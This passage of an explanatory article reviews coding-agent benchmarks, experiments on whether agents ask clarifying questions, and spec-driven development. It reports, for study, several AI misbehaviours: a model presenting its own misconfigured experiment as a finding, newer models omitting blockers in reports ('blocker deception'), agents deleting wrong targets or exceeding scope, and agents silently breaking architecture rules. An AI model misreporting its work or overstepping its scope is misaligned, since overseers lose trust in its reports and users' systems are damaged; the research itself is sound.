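An agent can reread its work before it stops and notice, without a reviewer, that its first version could be better. The research group Epoch AI has some evidence that current models do this too rarely. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) lists reliance on first attempts among the models' faults on research tasks.

Epoch's staff graded six models by hand on tasks from their own work, against the standard they expect of employees. No model met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

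*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first attempt that went wrong in the previous round of the same evaluation. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It would have found the mistake if it had looked into the empty answers and rerun the experiment with a higher limit.

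This evidence is indirect for software design because most of Epoch's tasks aren't programming. In the earlier round, the models also did better on clearly defined work, including coding, than on open-ended work. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the remaining tasks are partly the ones models still fail. But design in an existing project is more like the open-ended tasks, where a result can look finished well before it is good.

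### Blockers, quality points and scope

METR's maintainers judged finished patches case by case. The benchmark FrontierCode asks maintainers to write down their standards in advance, so that a program can grade any number of patches. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented the first version in June in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own coding models, so the company has a commercial interest in which skills a benchmark rewards.

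More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The agent also receives the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and must infer what else the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would.

Each grading criterion is either a blocker, where a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails it, or a non-blocker, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. For example, if five attempts at a task meet 90%, 80%, 80%, 95% and 70% of the weighted criteria, but the last two each fail a blocker, the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, although a maintainer could merge three of the five. A FrontierCode score is therefore usually lower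 than the share of attempts that pass every blocker.

The criteria cover more than the tests in older benchmarks:

- **Scope.** The grader can check which files the agent changed and how many lines it added, and a language model can check whether the changes stayed in the right place, for example inside a single function.
- **The agent's own tests.** These have to fail when the grader runs them on the original code. A test that already passes before the change proves nothing about the change.
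- **Code quality.** A language model compares the patch with a written criterion, such as a preferred design pattern.

Scope checks penalize an agent that modernizes three unrelated files while fixing one bug. Like the training criteria of Dong and colleagues, they could also discourage useful restructuring. A maintainer who writes the limits for a particular task can permit such restructuring, but only if they foresee the need for it.

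One task shows how a patch can work perfectly and still fail. The project, written in C++, prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems. It then has to use that function for every warning. Some warnings are several lines long, and the maintainers wanted the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to standard error.

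Both versions print the same text. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, Opus 4.8's version will put the first line of each long warning in the file and leave the rest on the screen. This is Parnas's concern on a small scale. The decision about where warnings go should sit in one function, but the agent's code repeats it at every long warning. This is a clear example of a specification gap that a structural criterion catches and a test of current behavior can't.

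### How current models score

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest FrontierCode score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. A FrontierCode score is hard to interpret without knowing which set of tasks it covers.

The version matters just as much. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, draws tasks from 55% more repositories and has 43% more blocking criteria. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. Cognition lists scores for the same models on both versions:

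| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

These models' scores fell by 9 to 27 points although the models hadn't changed, so scores from different versions can't be used to measure progress over time. In November, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on version 2.0, the best in its comparison and 3.6 points above Opus 5.5's October score. The 15-point difference between Fable 5.2's score and Opus 4.8's 34.3% from June doesn't measure how much agents improved.

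The harder version also separates the models more. The best and worst of these six were only about ten points apart on version 1.1, but nearly 28 points apart on version 2.0. Larger changes and stricter requirements seem to expose differences that smaller tasks hide. The new version doesn't make its maker Cognition's own model look better, since SWE-2 lost more than half of its score.

Much of the added difficulty comes from conditions that the prompt doesn't state but that an agent could infer from the prompt and the code. Cognition's term for meeting these conditions is thoroughness. In the web shop, a developer might report that the CSV export includes cancelled orders when the PDF export's copy of the query has the same bug. A thorough agent would fix both, while an agent on the shortest path would fix only the CSV query. But Cognition classifies thoroughness as part of correctness, so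 a low score on version 2.0 can reflect incomplete behavior as much as bad structure, and the overall scores don't separate the two.

These rankings have two further limits. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the models in that version ran in different agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so each score reflects both the model and the program. Cognition also said at the benchmark's launch that it had no plans to publish the tasks. Withholding them keeps models from learning the answers in training, but it means outsiders can't check whether the maintainers' criteria are reasonable.

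Existing human code doesn't always meet FrontierCode's criteria either. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because Cognition found subtle edge cases in review. Its standards are therefore stricter than those the projects applied to their own contributors.

### Tests that reject correct code

The tests were too lenient in the Django and `LOG_WARNING()` cases, but tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer inspection. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 tasks (27.4%) broken. Experienced software engineers, five for each flagged task, found 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken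 and has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use it.

Two of the four main faults are specification gaps in which the tests accept only one answer. Overly strict tests require implementation details that the prompt never mentions. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. If a hidden test for the web shop called a function named `export_orders_csv`, the working handler from the first example would fail because its author had named it `download_orders`, however well it was designed.

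The third fault, a misleading prompt, points the agent toward the wrong behavior. Only the fourth, low-coverage tests, lets incomplete work pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the investigator agents chose it in 4.1%. By either count, most of the broken tasks have a different main fault.

The best models nevertheless pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If every broken task were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be between 66% and 73%, so models must be passing some of them. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, but there are too few such tests to explain them all. In other cases the models probably guessed the expected detail or had seen the original fix in training.

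This weakens some of the evidence from SWE-Shield. More than half of its issues come from SWE-bench Pro, and some of the patches that count as failures there may have been correct. Mislabeled failures would make the link between passing the tests and following the project's rules look weaker than it is. The results from SWE-bench Verified also show little association between the two, but OpenAI had earlier found fundamental flaws in that benchmark's design and signs that models had seen its tasks in training. Epoch AI had previously estimated that only 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue, although METR had not picked the issues at random.

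According to OpenAI, the problem arises because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and not to recognize every other solution. FrontierCode tries to avoid this by using a language model to adapt the tests, or the application code around them, to the names and details in the agent's patch before running the tests. The task authors also write a valid solution that differs from the reference and check that the criteria accept it. By Lu and colleagues' own analysis, FrontierCode misclassifies 81% fewer solutions than other leading benchmarks.

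Adapting a test is reasonable when a function name doesn't match. It can't help when a structural criterion is too strict, because running a program can't determine whether an unexpected design is as good as the one the maintainer had in mind. A second maintainer might well disagree with the first, given that METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human changes their own projects had merged.

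## Experiments on asking questions instead of assuming

The agents whose work METR's maintainers graded had nobody to ask what the maintainers wanted, so they had to guess. In everyday use, an agent that reaches a specification gap can ask the user, look for the answer in the code, state an assumption and continue, or continue silently. The agent can often find the answer in the code, such as where the shop's other database queries are, but it can't find out there whether anyone plans a PDF export.

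When an agent doesn't mention a gap in the specification, it is hard to tell whether it noticed the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that research a topic and write a report, has a separate category for responses that show no sign that the agent noticed.

### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple rule is to ask when

$$p \times R > I$$

where $p$ is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, $R$ is the time it would take to redo the work, and $I$ is the time the question costs the user. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of guessing wrongly whether people who share a company account may see each other's orders, and a fix after release would take 60 minutes. The expected rework is 12 minutes, so a five-minute interruption is worthwhile. If a wrong date format is 10% likely and takes ten minutes to fix, the expected rework is one minute, and the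 agent should just pick a format.

Stating an assumption can be better than either asking or staying silent. If the developer needs one minute to read the assumption about company accounts, and correcting it immediately takes 15 minutes instead of 60, the expected time is 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 4 minutes, compared with five for asking and 12 for silence. But this only helps if the developer reads the note and the mistake is reversible. Mentioning the assumption does little good after the agent has deleted the wrong database.

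The rule also depends on the user knowing the answer. If users can answer only 40% of such questions, asking about company accounts saves an average of 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 minutes, which no longer makes up for the time lost to the interruption.

### Bug reports with the details removed

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether agents ask questions and whether the answers help. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as short summaries, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out enough detail that a coding agent couldn't solve it.

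In the full condition, the agent received the complete issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the vague condition, it received only the summary and couldn't ask questions. In the interactive condition, it received the summary and could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the complete issue and a list of the files to change. If the answer wasn't in that material, the simulated user replied, "I don't have that information."

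Interaction helped all six models, raising success rates by up to 74% over the vague condition. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information success rate, compared with 59% for Deepseek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. These percentages include issues the model could have solved from the summary alone, so they don't measure how much of the lost performance interaction restored. Sonnet 4 also took more steps in the interactive condition, averaging 75 compared with 65 in the vague one.

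The prompt in the interactive condition told the agents that the user was holding back useful details and that they had to ask for them. To find out whether models would ask without being forced to, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them a random mix of complete and vague issues and made questions optional. A neutral prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear. A stronger prompt said the agent's success depended on having all the relevant details.

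| Model | Vague issues missed, neutral prompt | Complete issues questioned, neutral prompt | Vague issues missed, strong prompt | Complete issues questioned, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
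| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The stronger prompt made Sonnet 4 better on both counts, but it made Llama question almost everything and Deepseek-v2 ask less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it performs about as well as Sonnet 4 on ordinary SWE-bench tasks. Fixing bugs and recognizing when to ask therefore seem fairly separate skills. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the individual rates are out of date.

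These gaps should also have been unusually easy to notice. The team found that its summaries contained code snippets, error messages and steps to reproduce the problem less often than real users' vague issues did.

The quality of the questions varied too. Sonnet 4 asked 4.03 questions per issue on average and Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.02, yet both gained almost the same amount of new information, measured by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of the task. The Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Deepseek-v2 asked immediately, often about implementation details that the user didn't know. Haiku 3.5 asked three questions from a fixed template for every issue. When Qwen 3 Coder asked which files to change, it often searched the project for them afterward.

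### Deleting the wrong branch

A failed bug fix usually requires little more than another attempt. Mistakes in operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, can be much harder to undo. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 families of such tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behavior of a tool.

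Each task family has 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts across all families. The versions vary in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared or live system (two levels). The environment and the correct action stay the same within a family, so differences in behavior should come from the wording. The agents ran without asking permission for each action, and a program compared the environment before and after each run.

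A run is a safe success if the agent does what the user intended and nothing more. Otherwise it may have acted on a wrong target, exceeded the necessary scope, or both. The table gives shares of all runs for the five combinations of agent program and model:

| Agent program and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
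| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% |

When the agents acted, they hit a wrong target or exceeded the scope in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, the range was 27.0 to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and the most mistakes of both kinds, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked.

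Agents did the most damage when the target was unclear. When the instruction identified the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. When the instruction was vaguest, with a phrase like "the old one" that fit several objects, only 8.6% were safe successes, and the agent acted on a wrong target in 75.1%.

By the rule above, agents should hesitate more when a mistake would do more damage. They barely did, acting in 65.5% of runs when the damage would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread. So agents took some account of how likely they were to be wrong, but almost none of how much damage a mistake would do.

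The agents also asked more often as the target became less clear, but the rate did not rise steadily as the intended action became less clear. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 30.2% of runs when the intended action was clearest, 63.1% at the third level and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is unclear, an agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, but when the intended action is vague, it has nothing concrete to ask about.

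UnderSpecBench measures guessing in general. Each task has one correct object and one correct scope, and the benchmark doesn't grade how an agent organizes code. It is relevant to design because it shows that agents often fill an obvious gap with a plausible guess, even when a wrong guess could be destructive.

### Training a model to ask

Because prompting worked unevenly, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (*Asking What Matters*, 2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to write questions before a separate coding agent starts work. On 250 issues with details removed, the agent solved 22.4% without any questions, 36.8% with answers to CLARITI's questions, and 41.6% with the complete issue. The answers therefore recovered three quarters of the loss. With answers to GPT-5's questions, the agent solved 35.6%, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per issue, compared with CLARITI's 3.0.

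Running a coding agent to test every set of questions during training would have cost too much. Instead, the reward was the average of four scores: whether the questions avoided asking for information already in the issue, whether they avoided repetition and generic wording, whether the user could answer them, and whether they asked about the kinds of information most associated with success. Training without the score for answerability left the agent at 24.4%, barely better than no questions at all. Even with it, the complete issue contained answers to only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, roughly the same as for GPT-5's. (A real user may know things that the issue doesn't mention.)

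The score for useful information is a problem if the aim is better design, because its weights are based on which details were associated with passing the tests. Error information has a weight of 0.340, while implementation details, which include constraints on how to build the solution, have 0.184. The uncertainty intervals for these weights overlap, so their order is tentative. CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per issue, and 12.3% of them concerned implementation details. That is about 0.37 per issue, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5. Training a model to ask what helps it pass tests may therefore make it ask less about structure.

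Training can also improve an agent's decisions about whether to ask. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in the IN3 test set, and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. IN3 doesn't test software design, though.

### What current agents ask and what they leave out

Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, so how often an agent asks depends on the program around the model as well as the model itself. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user, but they didn't test this.

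*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On tasks with missing or ambiguous information, the models asked questions in 26.6% of runs in an agent program called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three, including Codex. The researchers deliberately made these tasks incomplete, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents ask during ordinary work.

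In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described behavior close to the ask-or-assume rule. The model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. The announcement gives no figures for how reliably the model does this.

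OpenAI found in November that two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, in two of its tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that added instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section on "blocker deception".

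This is a different failure from not noticing a gap, since a missing file that stops the work is hard to overlook. Stating an assumption is easier than asking a question, but it can replace asking only if the agent's report is complete. A model that leaves out an obstacle may well leave out a design choice that caused it no trouble. The improvement in Codex suggests that the omission is partly a default that instructions can change.

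### Gaps that don't block the work

An agent can ask only about gaps it notices, and it mostly notices the ones that block its progress. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files the agent may open). They then checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it obeyed the original constraints.

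| What the instructions left out | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents usually got stuck when they weren't given the goal. When they weren't given the constraints, they completed the task as often as before but broke the rules almost every time. More importantly, they rarely asked about the missing rules. The 4.7% is hardly the agents' fault, because nobody can be expected to obey an unstated rule, and the tasks included tools that broke these rules.

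Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of asking by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same agent and model on the complete task. This raised the share of runs that met both standards by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the constraints were missing. Complete instructions led to success 76.5% of the time, so these gains imply that agents asked questions in roughly 30% of runs without a goal and 4% of runs without constraints.

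Structural requirements have the same property as these access and permission constraints. Putting the CSV query in the web handler doesn't cause an error, and the download works. The agent has no reason to consider whether someone will want a PDF next month, so it effectively sets the chance of a wrong guess at zero and, under the rule, never asks. Even if it notices the choice, most of the rework comes after its task ends, so it may badly underestimate how much rework a wrong guess would cause.

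Experiments on clarification mostly leave out software architecture. *ClarEval* (2026) rewrites clear coding tasks to make them ambiguous, for example by omitting the sort order, which anybody can see in the output. Ambig-SWE and CLARITI count a task as solved if the tests pass, so neither can show whether asking questions improves a program's structure. CLARITI also struggled with gaps that take a deep understanding of the code to detect, although GPT-5 handled these better.

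The wording of a design question affects whether anyone can answer it. The shop's owner probably has no opinion on where a database query should go, but would know whether customers will want other formats or whether support staff will need the same list. An agent could ask about likely changes and work out the structure from the answers. That would make some structural gaps easier for users to fill, but the agent would still have to know that the question is worth asking. A standing instruction to ask about future changes before adding a feature might help, though none of these experiments tested one.

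Even a rough statement of the constraints seems to help. In AM-Bench, compliance was 46.6% when the instructions mentioned the constraints ambiguously and 4.7% when they left them out. A team that already knows its structural requirements may therefore do better to write them down, even imperfectly, than to wait for the agent to ask.

### Too many questions

People delegate work to save time and attention. The request for a CSV download leaves about ten decisions open. If the agent asked about each one separately, at five minutes per interruption, the developer would lose 50 minutes. If writing the feature by hand takes an hour, the agent saves only ten minutes, not counting the time needed to review its code. Each question may still look reasonable to the agent, especially since even fairly reliable guesses are unlikely to match the intended design on every decision.

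Asking more questions doesn't reliably produce better results. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared sets of questions from GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, success leveled off as the number of questions grew, and the user could answer a smaller share of them. They suggest that irrelevant answers and failed questions clutter the information the coding agent receives.

Frequent interruptions may also make people less careful. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which Anthropic treats as a sign of approval fatigue. Many of those actions were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users had stopped reading. But a developer who clicks through permission prompts may answer a question about company accounts just as carelessly, and the agent would then act on that answer.

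Agents can lose less time to questions by grouping related ones or by continuing with other work while they wait, as GPT-6 Astra can in Codex. Approving a plan before coding also lets a developer correct several assumptions at once. If three questions take eight minutes together instead of 15 separately, more questions become worth asking, though one about the date format still isn't.

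## Experiments on writing the design into the task

A team that writes its structural requirements into the task doesn't have to rely on the agent to ask about them. O'Reilly's essay argues that once code is easy to produce, a project's success depends on specification and verification. A stronger claim is that the quality of an agent's code now depends more on how complete the specification is than on which model is used.

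One experiment allows a rough comparison of the two. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026), agents built a small task-management service with 25 routes (combinations of a web address and an action). In three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only the features, routes and data fields. In three others, it also received a prose description of an architecture. The architecture divided the program into seven components and gave each service its own data. Services could not call each other directly and had to communicate through an event bus, which passes on announcements such as "this task has a new assignee".

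All six runs implemented every route. Without the architecture, Sonnet wrote a flat set of handlers around one shared store of data, and no run produced an event bus. A judge model gave this code an average of 5.08 out of 10, compared with 8.42 for the code written with the architecture. When six models received the same prose architecture, their averages ranged from 5.58 to 8.42. Leaving out the architecture therefore lowered Sonnet's average by 3.34 points, more than the 2.84-point gap between the best and worst models.

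The comparison overstates the benefit of the specification, because two of the four scores behind each average measure how well the code follows the architecture, which the model wasn't given in the first three runs. A skilled human who hadn't seen it would have scored badly too. The score for general code quality is fairer, and it rose from 7.33 to 9.00. Three runs per condition is also very few, and the judge was Sonnet itself. Still, the result shows that a strong model may build a working service without producing anything like the architecture the team had in mind.

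Canedo also wrote the same architecture in five formats. Sonnet's average scores differed by only 0.17 points across the formats. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model, implemented 33% of the routes when given prose but all of them when given TypeScript interfaces, code that lists each function's name, inputs and outputs. The format seems to matter less for better models, but they still have to be given the architecture.

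### The download button, specified

According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a precise specification contains requirements, interface contracts, conditions that must hold before and after an operation, and acceptance criteria. O'Reilly adds non-goals, meaning things the agent should not build. For the web shop's CSV download, that could look like this:

```text
BEHAVIOR
A logged-in customer can download their orders as a CSV file, newest first.
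In a company account, the owner gets every order and other members
get only their own.
Above 10,000 orders, build the file in the background and email a link.
Log who exported which customer's orders, and when.

BOUNDARIES
One function, visible_orders(requester, customer), selects the orders to return.
Web handlers never query the orders table.
The CSV writer turns a list of orders into text and does not depend on logins or the database.

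The data rules require one row per order, with the columns order_number, placed_at, status, items, currency and total. These column names must stay fixed because customers' scripts may rely on them. Times are in UTC, and totals include tax. Refunded orders are included, but draft, unpaid and cancelled orders are not. Product names must be written so that a spreadsheet can't read them as formulas.

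NOT INCLUDED
Date filters, scheduled exports, changes to the existing order page.

EXPECTED CHANGES
A PDF export of the same orders next month.
Later, an export that support staff can run for any customer.

ACCEPTANCE CHECKS
Two ordinary members of a company account each get only their own orders.
A cancelled order never appears in the file.
An account with 300,000 orders gets an email, and the site stays responsive.
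No file in the handlers folder imports the database library.
```

The original request was nine words long, and this version is a little over 200. Ordinary tests can check most of the behavior and data rules. The boundaries are structural requirements, and the last acceptance check lets a program verify one of them. The expected changes, which the shop's owner could write, give the reason for the boundaries. Knowing that reason should help the agent with cases nobody listed.

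This specification rules out the short handler, but it also creates new gaps. It adds an emailed link without specifying how long the link stays valid or whether anyone who has it can open it. A wrong guess about either could expose a customer's orders.

Canedo's agents ran into a similar problem. When somebody comments on a task, the task's assignee has to be notified, but the architecture forbids the comment service from asking the task service who the assignee is. Given the prose description, the agents found workarounds in some runs, such as having the router publish the event a second time, and silently broke the rule in others.

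O'Reilly therefore recommends reviewing the specification before coding starts. One agent drafts the smallest specification that would be safe to build from, including its open questions. A second agent then looks for contradictions, missing failure cases and ways to pass the written criteria while violating the intent. This review might well catch the problem with the link, though the essay includes no measurements.

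### Spec-driven development

Several tools have turned this practice into a fixed procedure, known as spec-driven development. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, describe the sequence of documents that tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro prescribe. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, list Spec Kit's stages as Specify, Plan, Tasks and Implement. Applied to the shop, they would go roughly like this:

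1. The specification describes what the feature should do. Kiro keeps it in a file called `requirements.md`. Many teams use a fixed sentence pattern, such as "When a customer with more than 10,000 orders requests a CSV file, the shop shall email a link."
2. The plan, which Kiro calls `design.md`, describes how to build it. The `visible_orders` function and the separate CSV writer belong here.
3. The task list, `tasks.md` in Kiro, divides the plan into small steps: write the function and its tests, write the CSV writer, connect the handler, add the background job.
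4. The agent writes the code, one task at a time.

The second step matters most for architecture because a developer can move the query out of the handler by editing a sentence, before any code depends on it.

Teams also differ in what they do with the specification afterward. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) distinguishes three approaches. In spec-first development, the document guides the first version, and the code may later diverge from it. In spec-anchored development, the team maintains the document alongside the code and uses tests to keep the two aligned. In spec-as-source development, people edit only the specification, and a tool generates the code from it.

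Zaninotto (2025), in *Spec-Driven Development*, criticizes the approach as a return to waterfall development, in which a team writes heavy documentation before it starts coding. Zaninotto worries that layers of text files will get in the way of the quick adjustments that make software development work, and prefers working more iteratively in natural language. Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, replies that the aim is to pull designs "up", not up-front, which seems to mean that a team can discuss its design at a level above the code without finishing it before coding begins. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells the spec-driven tool Kiro, and has written for the Kiro blog.

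Practice looks closer to Brooker's description, at least in how often people use specifications. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and examined 266 active and popular repositories. Practitioners used specifications selectively, mainly for new features. They reported that specifications made agents more reliable but required more planning and reviewing.

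Zaninotto's worry about documentation also has some support. Practitioners agreed that a specification should capture intent, but many also filled theirs with implementation details. Agarwal and colleagues think these details may help the agent but make the document go out of date sooner. Practitioners mostly described comparing the specification with the code when they completed a change, not later. O'Reilly suggests that once the code exists, developers delete the text that only restates it and keep the business reasons, exclusions and safety limits. In the shop, the column list could be deleted once a test enforces it, but the note about support staff should stay.

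Canedo cites an experiment by Shafin and colleagues in which imposing a waterfall process on a group of agents made the code less correct for two of three models. Each task was to write a single class, which leaves little to design, so the process had little opportunity to help.

### What structural requirements cost

A longer specification gives the agent more to satisfy at once. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) measured how this affects whether the code works. Agents built the server for a site where users publish articles and comment on them, always from the same interface description with 19 operations. They started from an empty folder in each of eight web frameworks, under ten combinations of structural constraints, for 80 tasks in total. The same 291 assertions tested every result.

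At level L0, the task requires only the framework. L1 adds to this either a layered architecture or a particular database. L2 instead adds a database and either the architecture or an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets code treat database rows as objects. L3 adds the architecture, a database and an ORM. The architecture has four layers, for web handlers, business logic, data access and data structures. Each layer has its own folder and may depend only on the layer below.

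Eight combinations of agent program and model passed more than half of the assertions at L0. Their average pass rate fell from 78% at L0 to 49% at L3. The final conference version of *Constraint decay*, presented in October, also reports a loss of about 30 percentage points. Agents read about three times as many tokens per run at L3 as at L0.

Any run that broke a prescribed rule scored zero, but this penalty hardly affected the result. The loss is still 28 points without it, because at most 0.7% of the runs that passed the tests under constraints had broken a rule. The agents followed the stated structure but got the behavior wrong. In SWE-Shield, by contrast, agents that received the rules only after writing a patch still often broke them. The rules in *Constraint decay* are also easier to follow, since the architecture check covers only folder names and import lines.

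The architecture requirement accounts for only part of the 30-point loss. At L0, an agent can keep all the articles in memory, which is enough for tests that run in a single session. When PostgreSQL is required, the program must also connect to a database, create tables and translate every operation into queries, which makes the task itself harder. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one requirement and found an average loss of 9.1 points for the architecture, 14.3 for SQLite (a simpler database), 19.3 for PostgreSQL, and at most 1.5 for an ORM.

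A subset of 16 tasks adds the requirements in a fixed order, starting with the architecture. The table gives the share of assertions passed, and its last row gives averages calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent program and model | No constraints | Architecture | Plus PostgreSQL | Plus ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5-mini | 67.6% | 48.9% | 27.5% | 27.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 81.6% | 60.6% | 53.7% | 47.1% |
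| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 87.7% | 66.4% | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 76.7% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 16.6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi-K2.5 | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
| Average | 82.7% | 67.9% | 52.2% | 47.7% |

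Here the architecture alone lowers scores by about 15 points, nearly as much as the database. The paired comparison gave a lower estimate of 9.1, probably because it includes weak models and programs that already struggle with a database and so have less working behavior to lose. Results also vary a lot between models. MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly better with the architecture in both agent programs, while GPT-5.2 lost 29 points, though each cell has only 12 runs. GPT-5.2 then gained 21 points when the task prescribed an ORM. Dente and colleagues attribute this gain to a clearer idea of how the code should access its data, but it could also be chance.

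So prescribing an architecture does put the code's behavior at risk with some models, but MiniMax's results suggest that the risk isn't inherent in layering. The models are also several releases old.

The choice of technology matters at least as much. Averaged over three models, agents passed 51.4% of the assertions when using the Express framework and 18.5% when using Hono. Half of MiniMax's logic errors came from a default setting in another framework, Fastify, which rejects a certain kind of request if it has no content. One sentence in the specification about that setting might have prevented most of those errors.

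*Constraint decay* measures only the drawbacks of layers. It does not test whether they make later changes easier, which is the usual reason for prescribing them, because nobody changed the programs afterward.

### A specific design and the word "modularize"

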